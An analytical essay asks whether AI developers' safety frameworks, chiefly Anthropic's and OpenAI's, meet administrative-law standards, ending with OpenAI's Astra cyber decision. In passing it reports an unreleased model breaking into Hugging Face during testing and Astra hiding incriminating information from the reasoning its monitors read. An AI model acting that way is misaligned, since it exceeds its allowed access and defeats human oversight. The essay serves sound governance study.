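# Holding AI developers' safety frameworks to the standards of administrative law

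## What is global administrative law, and what are AI safety frameworks?

Administrative law governs how public agencies use their powers. Instead of writing detailed rules itself, a legislature usually passes a statute that gives an agency a task, such as keeping drinking water clean or licensing medicines. The agency's officials then write the rules, grant the licences and impose the penalties. These unelected officials can make decisions that close a factory, and administrative law controls the process they must follow when making them.

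Suppose an agency wants to lower the permitted level of a chemical in tap water. A statute must give it the power to do so, and it must follow its own existing rules until it has properly changed them. Lawyers call this legality. In the United States the agency would then normally publish the proposed limit, invite comments and consider them before adopting it, a procedure called notice and comment. The agency also has to explain the limit it chooses and address the main arguments against it, which is called reason-giving. A water company or a residents' group that still objects can ask a court for review. A judge who had no part in the decision then examines whether the agency stayed within its powers, followed the procedure and gave sound reasons. If the agency loses, the judge does not usually set a different limit, and the agency has to redo its decision.

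Countries weight these duties differently. *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart, 2005), the field's founding article, says that American courts closely review whether agencies take public comment and give reasons, while other national systems rely more on parliaments, central cost-benefit checks or experts. Central banks and national security bodies commonly face lower standards than other agencies.

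### Administrative law beyond the state

By 2005, bodies outside any single state were writing rules on bank capital, food safety, money laundering and many other subjects, and no national legislature or court fully controlled them. Kingsbury and colleagues called the result an accountability deficit. They defined global administrative law as the mechanisms, principles, practices and "supporting social understandings" that affect how accountable such bodies are. Above all, these should hold the bodies to "adequate standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision, and legality" and provide effective review of their rules and decisions. The definition includes voluntary procedures and habits as well as binding law. It covers general rules, decisions on single cases and routine oversight, which is roughly everything except treaty-making and settling disputes between two parties.

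The article sorts global administration into five types, which overlap in practice. The examples below come from the article and from the project page of the IILJ, the New York University institute that housed the research.

| Type | Who makes the rules or decisions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Formal international organisations | Bodies that states create by treaty or executive agreement | UN Security Council sanctions on named individuals |
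| Networks of officials | National regulators who cooperate informally | The Basel Committee, which coordinates rules on bank capital |
| National regulators acting within a global regime | Domestic agencies that carry out international rules | Agencies that apply the Basel Convention on hazardous waste |
| Public-private hybrids | Governments and private actors together | ICANN, for internet names and addresses; the Codex Alimentarius Commission, for food standards |
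| Private bodies | Business associations, NGOs and other non-state groups | The International Organization for Standardization (ISO); the World Anti-Doping Agency |

AI companies could only belong in the last row, the one Kingsbury and colleagues were least sure about. Domestic law usually treats a private rule-maker as a club, unless the state has delegated power to it. Private rules can matter much more across borders, where public institutions are scarce. ISO had by then adopted over 13,000 standards, and the World Trade Organization (WTO) relied on some of them. So Kingsbury and colleagues "cautiously" proposed to extend the field to private bodies whose cross-border work has particular public significance. Most of their examples are bodies that write rules for others, though, whereas an AI developer's framework governs the developer itself, and it is debatable whether that counts as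 regulation.

The article then looks for signs of each principle of domestic administrative law in the practice of global bodies. In the best-known case, the United States had barred shrimp from countries that, in its view, did too little to protect sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body faulted the United States for giving the exporting countries no formal chance to be heard or to answer the arguments against them. The ruling also became a leading authority for the duty to give reasons. On transparency, the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the WTO had all opened more of their internal papers after complaints about secrecy. In sport, an entirely private regime gave athletes accused of doping a written, reasoned decision and an appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport. The article also lists standards for the content of decisions. A measure should be proportionate,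 be rationally related to its aim, restrict people no more than necessary and respect expectations that the body itself has created. The article reports very little use of these standards outside human rights and trade law.

They acknowledged that the practice as a whole was limited. It was weakest in rule-making, where global bodies did not seem to make a practice of giving reasons for their rules. The Basel Committee was an exception. It posted drafts of its new capital requirements online, invited comments and gave reasons as it revised them, and the World Bank's private lending arm did something similar. Few bodies gave outsiders a right to take part in rule-making. The Security Council had no independent body to scrutinise its sanctions, and the UN refugee agency accepted only internal supervision. AI companies can therefore be judged by two very different standards. A developer that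 adopts a rule without explaining it falls well short of what American law requires of an agency, but does about what most global rule-makers did in 2005.

Fifteen years later, Kingsbury (2020), in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*, still described the spread of these procedures as gradual and uneven. Kingsbury also argued that, because the procedures take time and money, a body that only aligns technical standards, with modest effects on anyone else, may do better without them. They are needed far more where a regime may impose serious deprivations on people. A rule about when to release a model that might help someone build a biological weapon is hard to class with those technical standards, because most of the people it protects or exposes are outside the company.

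### Three grounds for such law

Kingsbury and colleagues offer three justifications, and they differ in how much agreement about values each one needs.

The least demanding ground is that a regime has to keep its parts answerable to its centre. It takes the existing order as given and requires only that everyone in it follow its internal law. Their main example is the World Bank Inspection Panel. People affected by a Bank-funded project can complain to the Panel that staff broke the Bank's own policies, which helps the Bank's board learn what its managers are doing. Applied to an AI developer, the test would be whether executives and staff follow the framework the company has adopted, not whether the framework is any good.

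The protection of rights is a stronger ground. Any body, national or global, that interferes with someone's rights owes them a hearing, reasons and independent review. The rights normally belong to whoever the body regulates directly, which may be a state (as with the shrimp exporters), a firm or an individual. The authors leave room for third parties who are affected less directly. Applying this ground to AI requires that extension, because a safety framework directly regulates the developer, while affected outsiders, such as the patients of a hospital that criminals attack with the developer's model, are third parties.

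Promoting democracy is the most demanding of the three grounds for global administrative law. Domestic administrative law holds officials to statutes passed by an elected parliament, and in many countries it also lets the public take part in rule-making. Beyond the state, there is no elected lawmaker, independent courts are mostly missing, and nobody has settled who "the public" would be. "The Emergence of Global Administrative Law" concludes that convincing democratic theories for the global sphere are still lacking. A company that invited comments from the whole world would therefore gain information and perhaps goodwill, but it could not claim the kind of mandate that an agency gets from a statute. The paper also warns that, on any of the three grounds, describing global power as administration may help those who already hold it to keep it, even as it gives critics a definite target.

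### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer says how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve that existed by December 2025. Anthropic calls its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its own a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind uses the title Frontier Safety Framework.

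Most safety frameworks follow an if-then pattern. The developer first describes a path to disaster, such as a person with basic scientific training using a model to make a known pathogen. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model would make that path meaningfully easier. Staff test each new model against the threshold. If the model reaches it, the company must have stronger safeguards in place before going further. The two main kinds are security to stop thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and measures to stop users from drawing out the dangerous ability.

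OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such levels. A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, while one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was the first model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

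METR breaks the documents down into nine elements and counts how many of the twelve contain each.

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Testing that draws out a model's full abilities | 7 |
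| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Accountability (internal or external oversight) | 12 |
| A procedure for updating the framework | 12 |

The counts record only whether an element is present, which is a low bar, and some are out of date. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded survey by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally.

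OpenAI's framework is among the clearer ones about who decides. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the process. At other companies, it can be hard to tell who has authority. The Future of Life Institute could not tell which body inside Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a release independently of the executives. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that only Anthropic described in detail anything like an executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies earned no score for internal audit commitments.

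Developers publish their frameworks and, in many cases, a report on each major model with the test results. In May 2026, OpenAI issued a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. The document commits OpenAI to publish a changelog within 30 days of any material update, with justifications for the changes. The harms it covers include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to OpenAI (2026), the older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and covers internal practices beyond what the law requires.

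It is unclear how far these frameworks bind the companies that write them. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would score 54%. The scores are low partly because companies write that they "may consider" a step or will take it "as appropriate", even when the step is as large as pausing development, so an outsider often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word. The scores measure only the written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it writes down.

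### Who has one

METR's twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six companies that made the Seoul promise but had not kept it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute later reviewed nine leading companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had frameworks. The institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, which are leading Chinese developers, and Mistral, the best-known European one, to publish full frameworks.

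The documents also change quickly. METR's *Published company policies* shows that Anthropic's policy went from version 3.0 in February 2026 to version 3.3 in May, and later to version 3.4. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). During testing, one of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The company said the old text no longer fitted the systems it was building and that outside organisations would take part in the revision.

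Competing developers also agree on shared approaches to safety through industry forums. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which has issued its own list of the components of a framework. OpenAI names the Forum among the bodies whose feedback it may use when deciding which risks to cover.

### Grading a framework against the principles

Three grades are enough to place a framework against each principle of global administrative law.

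| Principle | Meets it | Partly meets it | Does not meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | The developer publishes its framework and its decisions in enough detail for outsiders to check them | It publishes the framework but only the outline of its decisions | It keeps the framework to itself |
| Participation | It gives affected outsiders notice and a chance to comment before it adopts a rule | It consults people of its own choosing, or takes comments only afterwards | It adopts the rule without asking anyone outside |
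| Reason-giving | It explains its rules and decisions and answers the main arguments against them | It explains them but leaves the objections unanswered | It gives no reasons |
| Legality | Its rules are definite enough to break, and it follows them until it has properly changed them | It keeps to rules so loose that a breach would be hard to show | It departs from a rule that still stands |
| Review | Someone independent, with access to the evidence, examines the decision, and the developer has to act on the result | The reviewer lacks independence, access or any power to make the developer act | Only those who made the decision check it |

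Each grade needs a second mark to show whether the developer acts by choice or under a legal requirement, because executives can drop a voluntary practice as easily as they adopted it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn parts of it into law. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must submit a framework to the EU's AI Office.

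Older examples show how the two marks combine. In 2005 the Basel Committee voluntarily met the standard of reason-giving. The World Bank Inspection Panel partly met the standard of review, since it could investigate and recommend but could not halt a project. In the shrimp case, WTO law required the United States to offer foreign governments a hearing.

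## Are company safety frameworks a form of regulation?

Grading developers on consultation or reason-giving makes sense only if they do something like what regulators do. A safety framework might instead be just a longer version of a bakery's hygiene manual, on which nobody expects the bakery to invite public comment. In that case, a developer can write the framework in private and change it at will without doing anyone a procedural wrong.

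Regulation ordinarily means that one body sets rules for other people's conduct and can get them to comply. How closely a company's safety rule resembles this depends on what happens after the company writes it.

### From house rule to statute

Suppose a developer decides not to release any model that could help a novice make a pathogen until it has filters that block requests for that help. At this point the rule binds only the developer's staff, and the company's executives can repeal it.

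Rivals may then copy the rule. Mueller and Yoo (2025) point out in *Taking Standards Seriously* that one firm's design can become a de facto standard simply because the market accepts it. Their example is CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for computing on its chips, which was for a time almost indispensable for training advanced models. Companies have less technical reason to adopt a rival's safety rule, though. A company that avoided CUDA had to do without tools that everyone else relied on, while a company that ignores a rival's rule about pathogens has a model that runs just as well.

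Competitors may also agree on the rule in an industry forum. According to Mueller and Yoo, most standards come about in roughly this way, through organisations whose participants deliberate until they reach consensus, and adoption is usually voluntary. Agreeing on a rule is still closer to regulation than copying one, because the participants have made the rule for one another.

Finally, legislators may write the rule into a statute, and breaking it can then bring a fine. This comes closest to regulation, but the effect depends on the statute. If it adopts a common private standard, the group that wrote the standard ends up governing the whole industry with the state's backing. California's law instead holds each large developer to its own framework, so Anthropic gains no power over OpenAI. The state is the regulator, and each company writes much of what the state enforces against it.

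### The case that developers regulate

The best argument for treating frameworks as regulation is that executives acting under them weigh costs and benefits on the public's behalf. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how the company aims to ensure that its models' benefits exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a risk report explaining whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate. An agency that sets the limit for a chemical in tap water weighs costs and benefits in much the same way for the people who drink it.

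A company's choice of which dangers its framework covers also affects outsiders. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research institute GovAI, explains that Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy removed radiological and nuclear risks and added the risk that a model might sabotage the training of its successors. OpenAI makes similar choices when it decides which abilities count as "High" or "Critical".

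*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) makes the related argument that technology companies in general govern, de facto, the parts of digital life where no statute applies or nobody enforces the ones that do. The paper allows that users' consent to the terms and conditions has some role in justifying this authority. Consent can have very little role for catastrophic risk, because someone who catches an engineered disease may never have opened an account with the developer whose model helped to design it.

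Frameworks also spread, as the history of the capability threshold shows. Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, followed the if-then pattern and committed the company to pause if the required safeguards were not ready in time. The British government was meanwhile recommending "responsible capability scaling", under which companies set progressively higher levels of risk and meet each with stricter measures. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, assessed Anthropic's policy against that guidance and recommended thresholds that outsiders could verify. OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four levels of risk. Google DeepMind followed in May 2024 with a framework that set "critical capability levels". Later that month, at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be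 intolerable unless the companies reduced those risks.

The idea took eight months to get from one company's policy to an international pledge. Williams and Freund count eleven companies that have adopted similar frameworks since Anthropic did, and they write that many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

It is harder to say how much of this was rivals copying a leader. METR had proposed the general approach before Anthropic adopted it, and British officials were promoting their own version, so some of the frameworks may look alike because the companies were listening to the same people. Not all of the wording started with Anthropic, whose policy changelog lists "Capability Thresholds" as a new concept in October 2024, five months after Seoul. By METR's count, three of the twelve frameworks in existence at the end of 2025 had no capability thresholds, and the Seoul pledge gave nobody the power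 to make those companies add them.

Anthropic now addresses some of its policy to the rest of the industry. For each capability threshold, a table lists what Anthropic plans to do and what it recommends that every frontier developer do. One threshold covers models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. Anthropic believes any developer that reaches this threshold should make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the controls should also apply to the company's chief executive. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations by example, through industry groups and in its public policy work.

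An appendix to Anthropic's policy commits the company to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if there is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better and Anthropic could match it at similar or lower cost. A decision at Google DeepMind can therefore change what Anthropic must do under its own policy. This is an unusual way for rules to spread, because the company receiving the rule has agreed in advance to take it seriously.

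Companies' existing practices also seem to have influenced how much legislators were willing to ask of them. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most ambitious state AI bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It lists the safety framework among four measures that recur in American and international rules. The companies are now proposing federal laws too. OpenAI and Anthropic published their proposals eight days apart in June 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, and only Anthropic's would let the government block a deployment that failed its tests.

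If writing company safety frameworks amounts to rule-making, very few people take part in it. *Regulatory Markets* (2026) calls the general problem the "democratic deficit" of industry standards.

### The case that they do not

A sceptic can accept all these facts and still deny that they show regulation, because a firm that binds only itself regulates nobody. A chemical plant's maintenance schedule affects the neighbours' risk of being poisoned, and a haulage company's rules on rest breaks affect everyone else on the road. Both are safety management, which is usually something the state regulates rather than a rival form of regulation. If imposing risk on strangers were enough to make a company a regulator, administrative law's standards would require the haulage company to consult the public before changing its drivers' shifts.

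On this view, the tap-water comparison fails because the agency's limit binds the water companies, whereas Anthropic sets its threshold for itself. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how much frameworks vary in scope and enforceability.

The recommendations to the industry don't change the answer much either. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally, and no one else has to follow them. It says that third parties should govern all the relevant developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate. Setting an example and lobbying for a law are forms of influence, which trade associations and charities also have without being regulators. Even if a legislature adopts a company's wording, the statute's authority comes from the legislature.

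National law supports the sceptic, since it usually treats a private rule-maker without delegated power as a mere club. Ball (2025) illustrates what delegation might look like for AI, proposing that private bodies certify frontier developers under government authorisation and oversight. Participation would be voluntary, and participants would gain protection from liability when customers misused their models. A certifier could therefore deny a company a valuable legal protection, and no developer has a comparable power over its competitors.

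The founders of global administrative law warned that including private bodies in the field raised significant normative and practical problems. Their definition covers only private bodies that regulate, so a company that does not regulate falls outside it, even if it has enormous public significance.

Private law offers an alternative to public law. *Whither the Private in Global Governance?* objects that international lawyers keep applying public-law solutions to private relations, and argues that they should take private law seriously in its own right. The chemical plant's neighbours can sue for negligence, and its insurer can demand better maintenance. People harmed by an AI model might similarly sue its developer. Private law may well be the better way to deal with ordinary harms, but it is much less useful against a pandemic, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns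 and would come too late for the people who died.

I think the sceptic is right about a framework that stands alone, but it is not quite true that a framework binds only the company. Developers carry out their frameworks partly by restricting their users. Anthropic, for example, commits to maintaining filters against chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. If a filter blocks a virologist's legitimate questions, the virologist is subject to a rule the company made, and someone at the company decides who gets an exemption.

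### ISO, anti-doping and forest certification

The founders' examples of private regulators help to show what counts as regulation. Kingsbury and colleagues discuss ISO and the World Anti-Doping Agency, and mention schemes that certify sustainably harvested timber. The Forest Stewardship Council runs the best known of these schemes. *Global Governance as Administration* (Kingsbury, Krisch and colleagues, 2005) describes the Council as a private entity with detailed criteria for forest use.

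| Rule-maker | Whose conduct the rules govern | Why they comply | Link to public law |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO | Firms around the world | Markets expect it, and some regulators use the standards | The WTO relies on some standards |
| World Anti-Doping Agency | Athletes | They risk exclusion from competition | Weaker; the agency is tied to the Olympic movement |
| Forest Stewardship Council | Producers who seek its certificate | Buyers want certified wood | None needed |
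| An AI developer, through its framework | Its own staff and, indirectly, its users | Managers can discipline staff and cut off users | California and the EU attach legal duties to some frameworks |

All three of the founders' examples involve rules made for others. A company writes its safety framework for itself, so the framework resembles an ISO standard only after other companies have agreed to it or a legislature has drawn on it.

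Forest certification is a more useful comparison because it does not need the state. A landowner can ignore the Forest Stewardship Council and sell uncertified timber, but the Council regulates those who want its label, since it writes criteria for their forests and can withhold the certificate. Anthropic's recommendations resemble those criteria, but nobody inspects OpenAI or xAI against them or issues a certificate, and no customer asks for one. Anthropic suggests that independent standards bodies and auditors could review developers' safety arguments and enforce high standards through voluntary mechanisms, at least in the short run. If large customers or insurers insisted on a favourable review, the reviewing body would regulate AI developers much as the Council regulates landowners who want its label.

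An athlete who fails a doping test cannot take up the same sport at a different Olympics, which is why hearings and appeals matter so much in anti-doping. Kingsbury wrote about sport again in 2020, using a dispute over who may compete in women's events in elite athletics to argue that such procedures would probably matter more in some areas of private governance than in others. The blocked virologist has more options than the athlete, such as a competing service or a model with downloadable weights. Those options shrink if the leading developers all copy the same filters. Users may then have no alternative, even though copying gives no company authority over another.

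### When does private power become public?

No published work appears to test developers' safety frameworks against the principles of global administrative law, so applying those principles here is an argument by analogy. Two papers whose titles suggest this topic address other questions. José Ignacio Hernández, a law professor, considers the law that a future global AI agency would need in *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI*, published in The Regulatory Review. Caputo (2025) uses administrative law to examine which governance decisions people should delegate to AI systems in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*

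The nearest work is Schramm's *Infrastructural Ordering* (2026), which treats OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as actors of global governance. For Schramm, a company orders other people's lives when they depend on its system across many areas, they cannot easily replace it, and its technical design limits what they can do. One of Schramm's examples is the American military, which kept using Anthropic's Claude during the 2026 attacks on Iran even though the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk. Schramm considers the power of such companies public in its effects, although they are neither ordinary firms nor would-be states.

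This account explains why a developer's power over its users might call for public accountability, but it fits safety frameworks less well. Schramm focuses on power that companies build into their systems rather than power they exercise through written rules, so the filter matters more to the theory than the policy behind it. The theory also concerns people who depend on a model, whereas the people with most at stake in a rule about pathogens may not use AI at all and need protection from other people's access to it.

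In a separate article on what counts as law in the field, Kingsbury offers a stricter test, under which private ordering qualifies "only through engagement with public institutions". A framework that no public body requires or uses is therefore outside the field, even if many rivals copy it. One that a developer must publish and follow under California law is much more likely to qualify. A company can have both kinds of document, as OpenAI does with its Preparedness Framework and the separate document it wrote to show compliance with the new laws.

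Kingsbury adds that a body with less established legal authority has to rely more on "publicness", meaning qualities such as legality, rationality and proportionality. A developer would therefore need to show more of these qualities than an agency with a clear statutory mandate. However, *Taming governance with legality?* argues that resting the legitimacy of global administrative law on publicness amounts to privatising legitimacy. The worry for AI is that a company could consult widely, give careful reasons and then present itself as a rightful rule-maker, although nobody had given it that role. It is therefore safer to treat good procedure as something a developer owes to the people it puts at risk, and not as a source of authority over them.

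That duty need not cover the whole of a framework, because Kingsbury's exception for technical coordination can apply to part of a body's work. Kingsbury cites research on the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade body for the derivatives market. Much of its work falls under the exception, but some of it imposes major burdens on non-members. Safety frameworks contain a similar mixture. Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees, whereas it had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. The exact number is mostly a matter for the company, unlike the level of ability at which a model needs stronger protection against would-be bioweapon makers.

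## Do AI companies give reasons for their safety decisions?

American courts apply the strictest version of the duty to give reasons, and their leading case is about car safety. In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to fit airbags or seat belts that fasten themselves. Four years later, under a new president, the road safety agency cancelled the order before it took effect. The agency reasoned that nearly all carmakers would choose automatic belts that drivers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. Insurers sued, and in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled the cancellation unlawful because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone and had dismissed the benefits of the belts too quickly.

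Under the *State Farm* test, an agency must consider the relevant factors, connect its evidence to its choice and address obvious alternatives. Judges consider only the reasons the agency gave when it acted, not better ones its lawyers think of later. Judges do not ask whether they would have made the same choice.

A statute determines which factors are relevant to an agency's decision. AI developers have no such statute, and the nearest substitute is their own safety frameworks. Checking whether a company considered the relevant factors is a good way to find out what its explanation leaves out.

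### What Anthropic has to explain

Of the five developers compared here, Anthropic makes the most detailed commitment to explain its decisions. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 2026, Anthropic must name in each Risk Report the catastrophic threats it assessed and explain how it chose them. For every model covered, the report gives test results and other evidence about the model's abilities and behaviour, lists the safeguards in place and discusses how well they work. Anthropic must then assess the risk that remains despite the safeguards, threat by threat and overall, and, if it believes the benefits justify that risk, explain why.

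Anthropic must also review its earlier decisions, which *State Farm* does not require. In each report, it must discuss any departures from the safeguards described in the previous report and any published safety goals it missed. For some models that staff began using internally between reports, it must also discuss whether the decision to allow that use still looks reasonable.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, so a model can be in use before the next report appears. To partly address this, Anthropic promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model used only inside the company, the analysis is due within 30 days after Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.

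Anthropic must give extra reasons when it argues that a model adds little danger because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and relies partly on this argument, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. It must also explain the benefits of continuing and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. The additional scrutiny is warranted because every developer in a race can make the same argument.

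Anthropic has to defend going ahead, but it does not have to explain why it rejected alternatives such as a three-month delay or a release to vetted users only.

It may also leave things out of the public version. The policy gives four grounds for redaction:

- legal obligations, such as export controls or contracts
- intellectual property, including details of models and training methods
- public safety, where criminals could exploit the information
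- personal privacy

Anthropic writes that its reasons for redaction "include but are not limited to" those it lists. The broadest listed reason is confidential business information, since almost anything about how a company trains a model could count. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it warns that the justification will often be very general. Readers can therefore see where the argument is incomplete, even if they cannot tell how much is missing. In some cases an external reviewer sees a nearly complete version and comments on the redactions.

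### What the other developers publish

For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category of risk and its "reasoning for the deployment decision". For models above the High threshold, it also promises information about safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property, and it does not promise to mark the cuts. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* commits OpenAI to continue publishing its findings with each frontier release, which links the explanation to the decision more closely than Anthropic's timetable does.

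OpenAI keeps a fuller account of its reasons inside the company. Staff compile one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group uses both to make its recommendation. OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable ones. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are.

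OpenAI also gives reasons for some of its rules. When it dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, it explained that the risk did not fit its definition of severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It added that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions.

Google DeepMind publishes test results too. In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company compared the model with its framework's thresholds and concluded that the model had reached none of them. It explains less about what happens once a model gets close to one. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison posted on the forum LessWrong, quotes the framework's requirement that "appropriate corporate governance bodies" approve a response plan. The passage names three internal councils only as examples, so readers can't tell from it which body will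 have approved a plan or on what grounds.

Meta's 2025 framework is based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, which requires the company to consider what attackers could do without the model. OpenAI says the framework partly informed its own criteria for choosing which risks to track. The framework explains Meta's rules better than it explains the decision to release any particular model.

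xAI relies on numbers. METR notes that xAI and Magic put much more weight on quantitative benchmarks than most other developers. In August 2025, for instance, xAI set a limit for deployment of less than one dishonest answer in two on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check a limit like that easily, but the number alone does not explain why a model that lies 49% of the time would be acceptable. Timing has also been a problem. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the model card, with its safety results, in August.

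### The Astra decision

OpenAI reached its finding on Astra in stages. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level and was pausing work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that by 18 August the company had paused some training for two weeks and decided that it needed an approach that went beyond its existing framework. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, and it released the model two days later.

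These were two decisions, and OpenAI explained the first much better.

Under OpenAI's stated test, a model reaches Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI gathered evidence relevant to this test. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra's training had included some of the flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from recently disclosed flaws, and Astra did far better on it than the previous model,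 GPT-5.6 Sol.

The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts could supervise Astra during these attacks but not give it ideas. Astra broke into a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts realised that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections, so they gave Astra the official version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. It also took over a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

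OpenAI also published an outside result that appears to conflict with its own, without reconciling the two. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular may have used tougher targets, allowed less time or meant something stricter by "hardened". A court applying *State Farm* would want to know which of these explains the difference. It might also ask how one browser and one operating system amount to "many" systems. OpenAI had a sound reason to withhold the products' names, since the products may still be vulnerable, but outsiders can't judge how representative they were without knowing what they are.

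These gaps would matter more if OpenAI had decided that Astra was below the threshold. Rating a model Critical triggers stronger safeguards, so a mistaken Critical rating would mostly burden legitimate users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

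The hospital that criminals might attack with Astra has more at stake in the decision to release it. OpenAI reported that Astra, without the extra filters added when it is in use, refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for Sol. Four private testing organisations found no trick serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The company also published bad news. Its own searches had found new ways to get help with attacks, which it then took steps to block. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), issued on the day of release, listed among its seven main points that Astra was better than Sol at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors read.

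OpenAI did not publish the reasoning that connects this evidence to its conclusion. The framework requires the internal report on safeguards to assess how much risk of severe harm remains, but the public summary neither estimates that risk nor states what level would have been too high. The refusal rate shows that Astra is harder to misuse than Sol, but not that it is safe enough when attackers can keep trying.

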